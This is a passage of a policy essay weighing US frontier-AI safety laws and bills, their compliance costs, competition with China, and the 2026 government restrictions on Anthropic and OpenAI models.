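Verifiers may also need a reason to be careful. ARI thinks they should be liable for negligence once the public depends mainly on their work. CSIS worries that the duties and possible penalties for evaluators in Illinois and Michigan will discourage independent researchers, who are already scarce. A law could satisfy both by holding licensed verifiers liable for negligence and exempting researchers who study a model on their own initiative.

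### Six laws and bills compared

By December 2026 there were three serious federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would displace stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Both rely on private verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, hold models to government standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against outsiders. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For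 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Its sponsors were still asking for comments in November, so the details may change.

The table compares these bills and three existing laws with the conditions in the 2024 letter. "Unclear" marks a point that the published accounts of a bill leave open.

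| Law or bill | Makes practices public? | Gives a reason for strong plans? | Avoids needless burdens? | Who judges whether precautions are adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Weakly: small fines for breaking the company's own plan | Yes | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Somewhat: adds a yearly audit of compliance | Mostly | The developer |
| EU rules | Partly: companies can publish summaries | Yes: a duty to reduce risks, large fines and possible withdrawal of a model | Partly: covers more models and more kinds of harm | The Commission, in the end |
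| Revised FRONTIER Act | Probably: the July version did | Partly: outside verifiers and a power to block, but no binding standards | Probably | Verifiers and the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Yes: no release without approval | Doubtful: safe models have to wait too | The new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes: government standards and tests, liability and a power to block | Doubtful: the broadest duties of the three bills | The Commerce Department |

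None of the six clearly meets every condition. SB 53 avoids burdens largely by requiring little that the leading companies weren't already doing, so it also gives them little reason to do better. The federal bills with the strongest incentives are also the most likely to impose needless delays.

Among existing laws, the EU rules probably come closest, though the Commission has barely begun to enforce them. Of the federal bills, the SAFE AI Act best fits ARI's list. It is also the only one currently sponsored by members of both parties, though just one sponsor is a Republican.

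The revised FRONTIER Act gives outside verifiers no binding federal standard to check companies against. The obvious choice is then each company's own plan, and company B in the earlier example would pass. The government's power to block a dangerous model would help in extreme cases, but it would do little to improve a mediocre plan.

Whether the MONITOR Act would cause needless delays depends on the regulator's capacity to review models. Most companies would hardly notice a one-week review, but a regulator with ten qualified staff and a long queue would hold back useful models without making anyone safer.

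### Keeping a law up to date

Even a good law can quickly become obsolete. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the cyber tasks that models can complete become about six times longer every year. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, and by then the tasks would be about 14 times longer.

Regular review is the most common remedy. Anthropic proposes that an agency reconsider which developers the law covers at least once a year, and accepts that the list of risks may need to change too. California already reviews its definitions annually, but the legislature still has to enact any recommended change. The EU can act faster because the Commission can apply the Act's stricter duties to a smaller model on its own authority.

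Legislators can also put the lasting goals in the statute and let an agency fill in the details. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Secretary set "minimum quality standards". An agency can usually rewrite a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute, though the rewrite may still take many months. By delegating, the legislature gives up some control, so it has to decide how much to trust the agency.

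ARI would add a ratchet, under which the regulator would update its standards on a fixed cycle but could never let the public's margin of safety fall below the previous cycle's level. Companies could drop a technical requirement that better science had made unnecessary, as long as the result was at least as safe. This would prevent the kind of backsliding seen in companies' own plans. It could also lock in a mistake, because safety margins are hard to measure and a regulator might keep a useless test rather than risk a lawsuit over whether removing it had lowered the margin.

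A regulator also needs to know when its standards are about to become obsolete. ARI's blueprint would require developers to report confidentially every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and to report any major change within four business days. Automated research could speed up progress in every other area, so a regulator that saw a sudden jump would know to bring its next review forward. The SAFE AI Act would go further by allowing CAISI to require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which could give regulators time to update the rules.

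Finally, a law can have an expiry date. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress's auditors would review each part before then. An expiry date removes a bad law even if Congress never repeals it, but a good law could also lapse because Congress failed to act.

A simple calculation shows when the protection is worth having. Let *q* be the chance that the law turns out to be harmful, *H* the harm it would then do each year, and *B* the yearly benefit if it turns out to be good. Suppose Congress would never renew a harmful law or repeal a good one, and is equally likely to neglect a repeal or a renewal. An expiry date is then better than none when

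*q × H > (1 − q) × B*.

If there is a 20% chance that the law is harmful, an expiry date makes sense only if the harm it would do each year in that case is more than four times the good it would otherwise do. That condition is hard to meet for a light disclosure law but much easier for a licensing system, which could hold back valuable models for years.

An expiry date may make Congress less likely to neglect the law. It doesn't guarantee that Congress will reconsider it, though, as the supposedly temporary ban on internet taxes showed.

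## What a mandate would cost, and who would pay

The worked example about waiting used a cost of $2 million a year for a simple law. That is what California's Department of Justice expected to spend on its own staff and consultants, and it excludes anything developers would spend. A law can also delay useful models, make it harder for small companies to compete and help foreign rivals catch up. These harms are harder to estimate than compliance costs and could be far larger.

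### Compliance work

California's Department of Justice told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) that SB 53 would require about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. This estimate covered the July 2025 version of the bill. The final version dropped the audit requirement and sent incident reports to a different office, so the cost to taxpayers may have changed. The committee gave no figure for developers' costs.

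Under New York's amended RAISE Act, large frontier developers owe assessments that cover the state's administrative costs, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A more powerful regulator would cost more. A proposed ballot measure in California would create a commission to oversee frontier companies. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties.

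There seems to be no official estimate of what developers spend to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice. The most detailed independent figure is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with a strict European Parliament draft of the AI Act. It assumed each model would need five extra staff for three to five months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. The total is about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, or 0.07% of the €2 billion needed to build it. For a model trained with a hundredth as many operations, the total is about €0.8 million, or 1.3% of the cost of building it.

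The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, counted the full price of the chips, which makes the percentages look small because a developer can use the chips again for the next model. Its estimate also leaves out the cost of new safeguards and of any delay. But the group assumed that the model would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), which criticizes the RAISE Act, reaches a similar sum by a much weaker method. Rinehart asked several language models to read the June 2025 bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Even at $400 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $1.1 million.

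Official estimates are not much more reliable. The US Commerce Department once proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that trade groups called this far too low. It also cites a 2018 review in which federal auditors found that one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

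*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a more alarming estimate, that the AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. The estimate comes from a 2021 study of individual AI systems, when the proposed Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so it is little help in judging the cost to frontier developers.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. If eight companies each released four large models a year and spent €1.4 million (about $1.5 million) on compliance for each, they would spend $48 million a year, and the cost of California's staff would bring the total to $50 million. Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Some of the $50 million isn't new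 spending, because the leading companies were already doing much of the work.

### Delayed releases

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report on a new model by the day of release but doesn't require anyone to approve it, so any delay should be short. A law that made companies wait for a regulator or an outside evaluator could delay releases much longer.

If a mandate delayed a model's release, users would bear most of the cost. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, argues that competition between developers may leave most of the economic value of frontier AI with users. A developer's lost revenue would then understate what society loses when a good model comes out late.

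The loss from a delayed release is also easy to exaggerate. Users can keep using the previous model or switch to a competitor's, so in a week's delay they lose only the difference between the new model and the best one already available.

### What a law would have to prevent

The earlier test of whether a law is worth having needs a term for delay. Let *Δp* be the cut in the yearly probability of a disaster (*p × r* in the earlier formula), *w* the delay in weeks and *V* the yearly value of the improvements it holds back. *L* is still the loss, and *C* is now only the yearly cost of compliance. The law pays for itself if

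*Δp × L > C + w × V / 52*.

If the covered companies together spend $200 million a year on compliance, four times the estimate above, the law must cut the yearly probability of a $1 billion harm by 20 percentage points to offset that cost alone. For a $1 trillion harm, a cut of 0.02 points is enough.

There is no good figure for *V*. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Marar 2026) quotes an industry forecast that AI will add $3.7 trillion to the US economy by 2030. If that value arrived evenly over five years, each year's improvements would be worth $740 billion a year, and delaying them all by a week would cost about $14 billion. That is surely too high, because much of the growth would come from businesses learning to use models they already have. If new frontier models added $100 billion a year instead, a week's delay would cost about $2 billion.

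The table gives the cut in yearly probability, in percentage points, that would justify each level of cost.

| Yearly cost of the law | $1 billion harm | $100 billion harm | $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million: compliance, from the estimates above | 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| $200 million: compliance, with a wide margin for error | 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| $2 billion: compliance and a week's delay | Impossible | 2 | 0.2 |
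| $14 billion: the same, using the industry forecast | Impossible | 14 | 1.4 |

If a law removes a twentieth of the risk, as in the earlier examples, even the $50 million law would cover its cost by preventing $1 billion disasters only if one would otherwise happen every year. The state laws count $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, but disasters of that size can't justify the laws on their own, so the case for them depends on much larger disasters.

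US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, compared with the roughly 1.3 million Americans killed by Covid-19. For a $1 trillion disaster, the $50 million law breaks even if the disaster would otherwise have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and the $2 billion law breaks even if that chance is 4%. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted pandemic has a 1% chance each year should therefore support a cheap disclosure law but oppose one that delays every model by a week, unless the stricter law would be much more effective.

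### How much Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the same value of life to ask how much society should pay to avoid extinction. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. During the pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

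Jones's main example assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1% and that spending could eliminate up to half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, but in 33% of the simulations the best amount to spend was zero. In the model, spending is worthwhile only when

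*ξ × T × W > 1*,

where *ξ* is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main example this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the extinction risk is only 0.1%, *W* falls to 0.06 and the result to 0.3, so society should spend nothing.

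Jones's result is a good reason to doubt that $50 million or even $2 billion a year is too much to spend on a danger of this size. It is a weaker reason to pass a particular law, because Jones assumed a value for how well spending works, and nobody knows that value for AI safety research, let alone for safety plans.

Counting extinction also means that a tiny reduction in risk would justify a law's cost. If each life is worth $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $50 million law would pay for itself by cutting the yearly risk of extinction by one in 68 million. Nobody could detect a change that small, and a law that raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by giving a less careful developer an advantage, would do as much expected harm as its entire cost. For anyone who takes extinction seriously, a law's effect on safety therefore matters far more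 than its cost.

### The charge that big companies want the rules

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, made the best-known version of this charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. In his version, the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit if regulation kept out competitors.

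David Sacks, another venture investor, was Trump's AI adviser in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A year later he attacked a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

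Both men and Anthropic have money at stake, so their motives are weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be leading companies supporting rules whose costs fall mainly on smaller rivals, leading companies resisting rules that would bind only themselves, or fewer companies entering the market after a law passes.

SB 53 partly fits the charge that big developers promote regulation to hold back rivals, since it cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival without a safety plan. But most of the organised industry opposed the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, among the opponents, and a few small AI companies such as Elicit among the supporters.

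Anthropic also says that transparency rules should apply only to the largest developers, to avoid burdening start-ups. California's legislators narrowed their bill in response to its opponents, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), neither California's law nor New York's applies to small developers.

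A revenue threshold protects start-ups, but it doesn't remove the advantage of size. If compliance costs $6 million a year, it takes 1.2% of revenue from a company with $500 million and 0.012% from one with $50 billion. If the law also requires outside evaluations, the largest developers may be able to book the few good evaluators first. Legislators could reduce both problems by charging companies in proportion to their revenue and paying evaluators from a common fund. If a leading company supported a mandate but opposed this change, that would be some evidence that it wanted an advantage over smaller competitors.

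### Where to put the computation threshold

Sacks is right that a fixed computation threshold covers more companies every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A threshold set relative to the largest model trained so far would cover only about 15 new models a year.

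But Sacks's own measure of the frontier looks too high. In November he said that leading models used 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A law with a threshold near 10²⁷ would have missed those models.

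A low computation threshold does little harm to start-ups if the law also has a revenue or spending test. Anthropic's June framework included such a test, so a start-up that trained a model above 10²⁵ operations would have had no obligations until its revenue or research spending became very large. Sacks's criticism would be justified for a bill without one.

### What privacy law can teach

Critics of AI regulation often point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Marar says a 2022 study found that 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the European market. But the study Marar appears to mean, by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues, found that about a third of existing apps left Google's app store and the number of new ones fell by half.

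This is good evidence that a badly fitting rule can drive out small firms, but the GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including a lone developer whose app has no revenue. Many of the apps that left may also have had few users. A law on frontier developers would not cover a comparable number of small firms.

Marar also cites an estimate that complying with California's privacy law cost businesses $55 billion. The law affected between 15,643 and 570,066 businesses, according to the same estimate, so the average cost per business was between about $96,000 and $3.5 million. At that rate, eight frontier developers would pay between $0.8 million and $28 million in total. The privacy law's total cost was high mainly because so many businesses had to comply.

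The comparison with privacy law could also understate the effect on start-ups. Thousands of them build their products on a few frontier models. A law that delayed or restricted those models would affect all of these start-ups, even if it placed no duty on them, and no study of privacy law measures that effect.

Even some critics of AI regulation accept a narrow law. Sebastien Laye, an AI entrepreneur, complains in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* that the GDPR reduced the number of new apps. But he would require the handful of companies training the largest models to publish safety protocols, report incidents promptly and protect whistleblowers, which is close to what SB 53 does.

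### Open-weight developers

Researchers can study open-weight models closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. But the developer can't monitor users, fix a faulty filter or withdraw the model.

Having to publish a safety plan costs an open-weight developer about as much as any other developer, but a duty to monitor users or shut a model down could make open release impossible. People raised this fear about SB 1047 in 2024, and legislators amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled.

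Anyone with modest skill can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, so a developer that was liable for every later misuse might stop publishing weights. A fairer rule would base liability on whether the developer had tested the model with its safeguards removed before releasing it.

If those tests show that the model would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, a closed developer can add filters and still release it, but an open developer may have no safeguard that would still work once the weights are public. The open developer could then meet the standard only by keeping the weights private, which would be a real loss to the model's legitimate users. Advocates of safety rules should accept that loss openly, since preventing such a release is one of the rules' main purposes. The law should place little burden on open developers whose models pass the tests.

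Revenue thresholds affect open developers unevenly. Meta and Google have revenue well above $500 million, whatever they charge for their models. A developer that gives its models away may earn very little even if millions of people use them, in which case it would have only California's lighter duties.

American restrictions might also send users to foreign models. The two leading open-weight models in AISI's comparison were Chinese. Eden (2026) points out in *New York's RAISE Act* that the Act's wording could cover Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, but that New York has no practical way to obtain records or collect penalties from a developer with no presence in the United States. Such a developer could keep supplying New Yorkers while its American competitors complied.

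### Competition with China

The argument from China is that powerful AI will bring military and economic advantages, that China is close behind, and that rules binding only American companies will help it catch up. If it is right, the break-even formula needs another cost. A law that raised the annual chance of a $1 trillion loss to a rival by one percentage point would have an expected cost of $10 billion a year, far more than the cost of the paperwork.

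How much a law shortens the American lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or development. AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to five months, or about 20 weeks. If every American model comes out a week late, the gap shrinks by only one week in total, because developers can keep using each model internally and start on the next one. If the law slows development by a week six times a year, and China doesn't slow down, the lead disappears in a little over three years.

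Safety plans and incident reports should cause hardly any delay of the second kind. The argument is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. People who think rapid growth is the main danger may still want the limits, but they would need a way to get China to accept limits too.

One reply is that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that spies copy the best American model and wipe out a 20-week lead. Security rules that halved that chance would preserve one week of the lead on average, enough to make up for a one-week delay. This is a better argument for a law that sets a security standard than for SB 53, which lets each company choose its own level of security. Better security for weights also wouldn't prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another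 model's answers, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in 2025.

The other reply is that China regulates AI too. Rules in force since 2023 require providers of public chatbots able to influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). California requires neither. A Chinese standard from 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to test for. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments.

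Chinese developers face official checks before a release, possibly more than American developers do. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules mostly cover content and ordinary security. To pass the assessment, a provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", which does not stop the model from helping someone make a pathogen. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results.

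Zhang and colleagues want China to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make its frontier developers adopt safety plans with capability thresholds, much as California does. They argue that this would fit the country's emergency system, which already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If China adopted and enforced these rules, American companies would lose less by complying with similar ones at home.

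## Whether a statute would increase or limit government power over AI

A government that can decide whether a model is safe enough to release can abuse that power. It could approve a supporter's model in a week and delay a critic's for months. Officials could hint that approval would come sooner if the model gave different answers about an election, and users might never find out.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that American officials could gain the kind of control over chatbots that Chinese officials already have. If a company needs White House approval to sell a new model, officials can demand concessions in return, which might come to include limits on the model's output.

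Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, gives the Cato Institute's version of the argument, predicting that an agency with power over AI releases would fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, punish those out of political favour and leave everyone unsure of the law. He compares such an agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he says can put a drug through extra reviews for political reasons. He thinks retaliation is especially likely with AI because people use it to produce speech.

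Dean Ball worries more about honest mistakes that become permanent. In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he warned that "regulation invites path dependency". For example, open-weight models might spread power that would otherwise gather in a few companies, and a law that made open release difficult would prevent that before anyone knew whether it mattered. He admitted that open release might also turn out to be terrible. Rules written for finished models would also fit badly if future models kept learning after release. He concluded that governments should take small steps now and leave ambitious ones until later, and he supported SB 53.

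Both objections are much stronger against requiring government approval than against requiring disclosure. California receives companies' safety plans but can't block a model, and a politician who wanted to punish a company could do little with a fine of at most $1 million. Withholding the approval required by the MONITOR Act could hurt the company far more.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It required agencies to design a voluntary testing process by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Under section 3(c), nothing in section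 3 authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

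The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which Amazon had reportedly demonstrated to the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' accounts, and outsiders still can't tell which is right. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

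Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

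The department had often used private letters of this kind to restrict chip exports, but treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had published opinions that remote access to software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to such access. Rozenshtein, a law professor, still thought the legal authority "facially plausible". A court challenge would have been difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

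On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department withdrew the remaining controls four days later, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards that more often passed users to a weaker model. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but the controls lasted only 18 days, so the courts had little time to decide whether they were lawful.

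Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this arrangement was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases.

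CAISI, the federal testing body, examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI permission, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

### Why critics called it licensing

People who usually disagree with each other thought the official was wrong. The left-leaning Center for American Progress (CAP) wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme was voluntary "in name only". The free-market R Street Institute argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that the order to Anthropic was the very preclearance that Trump had disclaimed. Londoño called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise".

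The word is almost literally correct for Anthropic, since the letter required a licence. OpenAI's case is less clear. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the government on the release since before the order against Anthropic. Altman later praised the government's technical abilities and said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials. But OpenAI had just seen a rival's best product become unavailable, so it couldn't treat a government request as purely voluntary.

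Critics also suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the export order. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon called the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company before. The digital-rights group EFF described this as unconstitutional retaliation and reported that a court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

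The request to OpenAI is evidence against the theory that the government acted only out of spite, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request. Outsiders can't tell how much of that difference was due to the models and how much to the administration's feud with Anthropic, because the government published neither its standard nor its evidence.

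Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, made this complaint more precise. Frazier, who had criticised New York's safety bill a year earlier, applied four traditional tests in the article, which the Cato Institute published:

- People should be able to know the rules that govern them, but the public learned of the order from Anthropic.
- Rules should exist before anyone has to obey them, but hardly anyone expected the government to use export law this way.
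- Officials should act only where they clearly have authority, which was doubtful here.
- The government should treat like cases alike, but other companies also offered models with advanced cyber abilities.

The last test depends on how similar the models were. Sacks had earlier said that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and had praised OpenAI for releasing it widely, so it is hard to justify treating the models differently based on capability alone. Different safeguards might have justified it, but then the government should have explained how they differed.

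CAP says the administration remained secretive after the models returned, reportedly finishing its testing framework in early August and declining to publish it. CAP points out that officials could then secretly name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. The example is hypothetical, and CAP often opposes the administration, but such a decision would be hard to discover without published rules.

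### Ball's certified auditors

In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, 26 June 2026), Ball agreed that catastrophic risks were real and that the administration was right to want to act on them. He thought its main mistake was to restrict models without knowing what would make one safe enough. He predicted that it would refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard.

That prediction proved wrong within two weeks, when the government let Fable 5 return to the public and GPT-5.6 be released, without a published standard. Ball's complaint that companies didn't know what they had to do was sounder, and it applies even when the government allows a release.

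His solution builds on the safety plans that companies already publish. Congress would turn the state laws requiring those plans into federal law. Government-certified private auditors would check whether each company followed its plan and examine how it managed AI systems that do AI research. Separate auditing bodies might cover cyberattacks, biological risks and automated research. Congress could require companies to be certified, or encourage it by giving certified companies some protection from lawsuits or by having agencies buy only from them.

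Ball prefers private auditors because they could pay experts more, get computing power faster and change their methods more easily than a government agency could. He also thinks foreign governments would trust them more than an American agency. He was affiliated with Fathom, which promotes such auditors, and was about to join OpenAI, which they would audit.

The proposal would make political favouritism harder, because officials would approve auditors instead of models. To punish one company, an administration would have to pressure an auditor or withdraw its licence, which would probably leave more evidence than a private letter. Favouritism would still be possible, though, since an auditor whose business depends on a government licence has a reason to please the government.

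Another weakness of checking companies against their own plans is that a company can write an easy plan. Ball accepts this criticism but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading companies are best placed to try, and that auditors working inside them would gradually learn which practices should become general rules. This answer is better for loss of control than for cyberattacks, which a regulator could already test for.

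### Published rules or discretion

The events of June weaken the idea that Congress can keep government out of AI by not passing a law. It had passed none, and officials still took one company's best models off the market and delayed another's. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that the Commerce Department may be limited to private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

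Several sceptics of regulation therefore asked Congress for a statute. Rozenshtein, who had opposed SB 1047, wanted Congress to set standards and a process for restricting models. Frazier asked for a national framework. Londoño still thought FDA-style approval was a bad way to govern AI, but considered the improvised version worse in some respects. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, the newsletter Out of Control, which also opposes licensing, called for a law with clear standards and transparent procedures.

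In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball used the FDA to illustrate the legal safeguards they were missing. The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons that Congress has listed. It has to explain the refusal in detail in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Politics still affects its decisions, but officials have to give technical reasons that others can check.

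This is a strong argument for a law that restrains officials, but a weaker one for safety duties on developers, because Congress could deal with the abuse more simply by declaring that using a model over the internet is not an export. The best reply is that a dangerous model would still appear eventually, and officials with no proper way to stop it would look for another improper way. A law with both a safety standard and a limited emergency power would give them less excuse to do so.

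A new statute doesn't by itself take away the government's existing powers. Suppose Congress creates a regulator that can block a model only for listed reasons, and the regulator clears a new model. If the 2018 export law is unchanged, the Commerce Department could still block the model by sending the developer a letter, so the statute would have given the president a second way to block models.

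To replace the old powers, the statute would have to make its own procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model on safety grounds. CAP comes close by asking for disclosure and court review "regardless of the authority used". Anthropic's list of safeguards has no such clause.

Two episodes suggest how well an exclusive procedure might work. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because Congress had decided five years earlier not to give presidents that power. In 1978 Congress made a new law the "exclusive means" for wiretapping foreign spies inside the United States, yet after the attacks of September 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretaps outside it, and the public found out only in 2005. An exclusive procedure would give a developer a much better case in court,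 but it wouldn't help if the president acted in secret or the developer was afraid to sue.

### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic's June framework suggests several limits on an agency that can act against unsafe models. A good way to judge these limits is to ask what they would have changed in the dispute over Fable 5.

The agency might have to go to court to obtain a penalty or a restriction. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it could issue an order first, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it. Under such a rule, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence about the jailbreak instead of describing it to Anthropic over the phone or in a meeting.

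The agency could also act only on grounds listed in the law. From what the public knows, Amazon's discovery would not have met any of them, so the agency would first have had to persuade the outside evaluator to look again. This safeguard would have prevented a needless shutdown if Anthropic's account was right, but it would have left a working cyber weapon on sale for longer if Sacks was right. Any such limit would also delay justified orders, so much depends on how quickly the evaluator has to respond.

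Under the equal-treatment rule, the agency would hold all models of similar ability to the same standard and ignore anything unrelated to their risks. Anthropic could have pointed to GPT-5.5 and demanded an explanation for any difference in treatment, and the agency would have had to disregard the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

A right of appeal helps a developer only if courts rule quickly. Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, an 18-day suspension takes up about 13% of it, even if the developer eventually wins. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, especially when the evidence is secret. ARI's proposed 72-hour limit on emergency orders would therefore protect developers better than a general right to sue.

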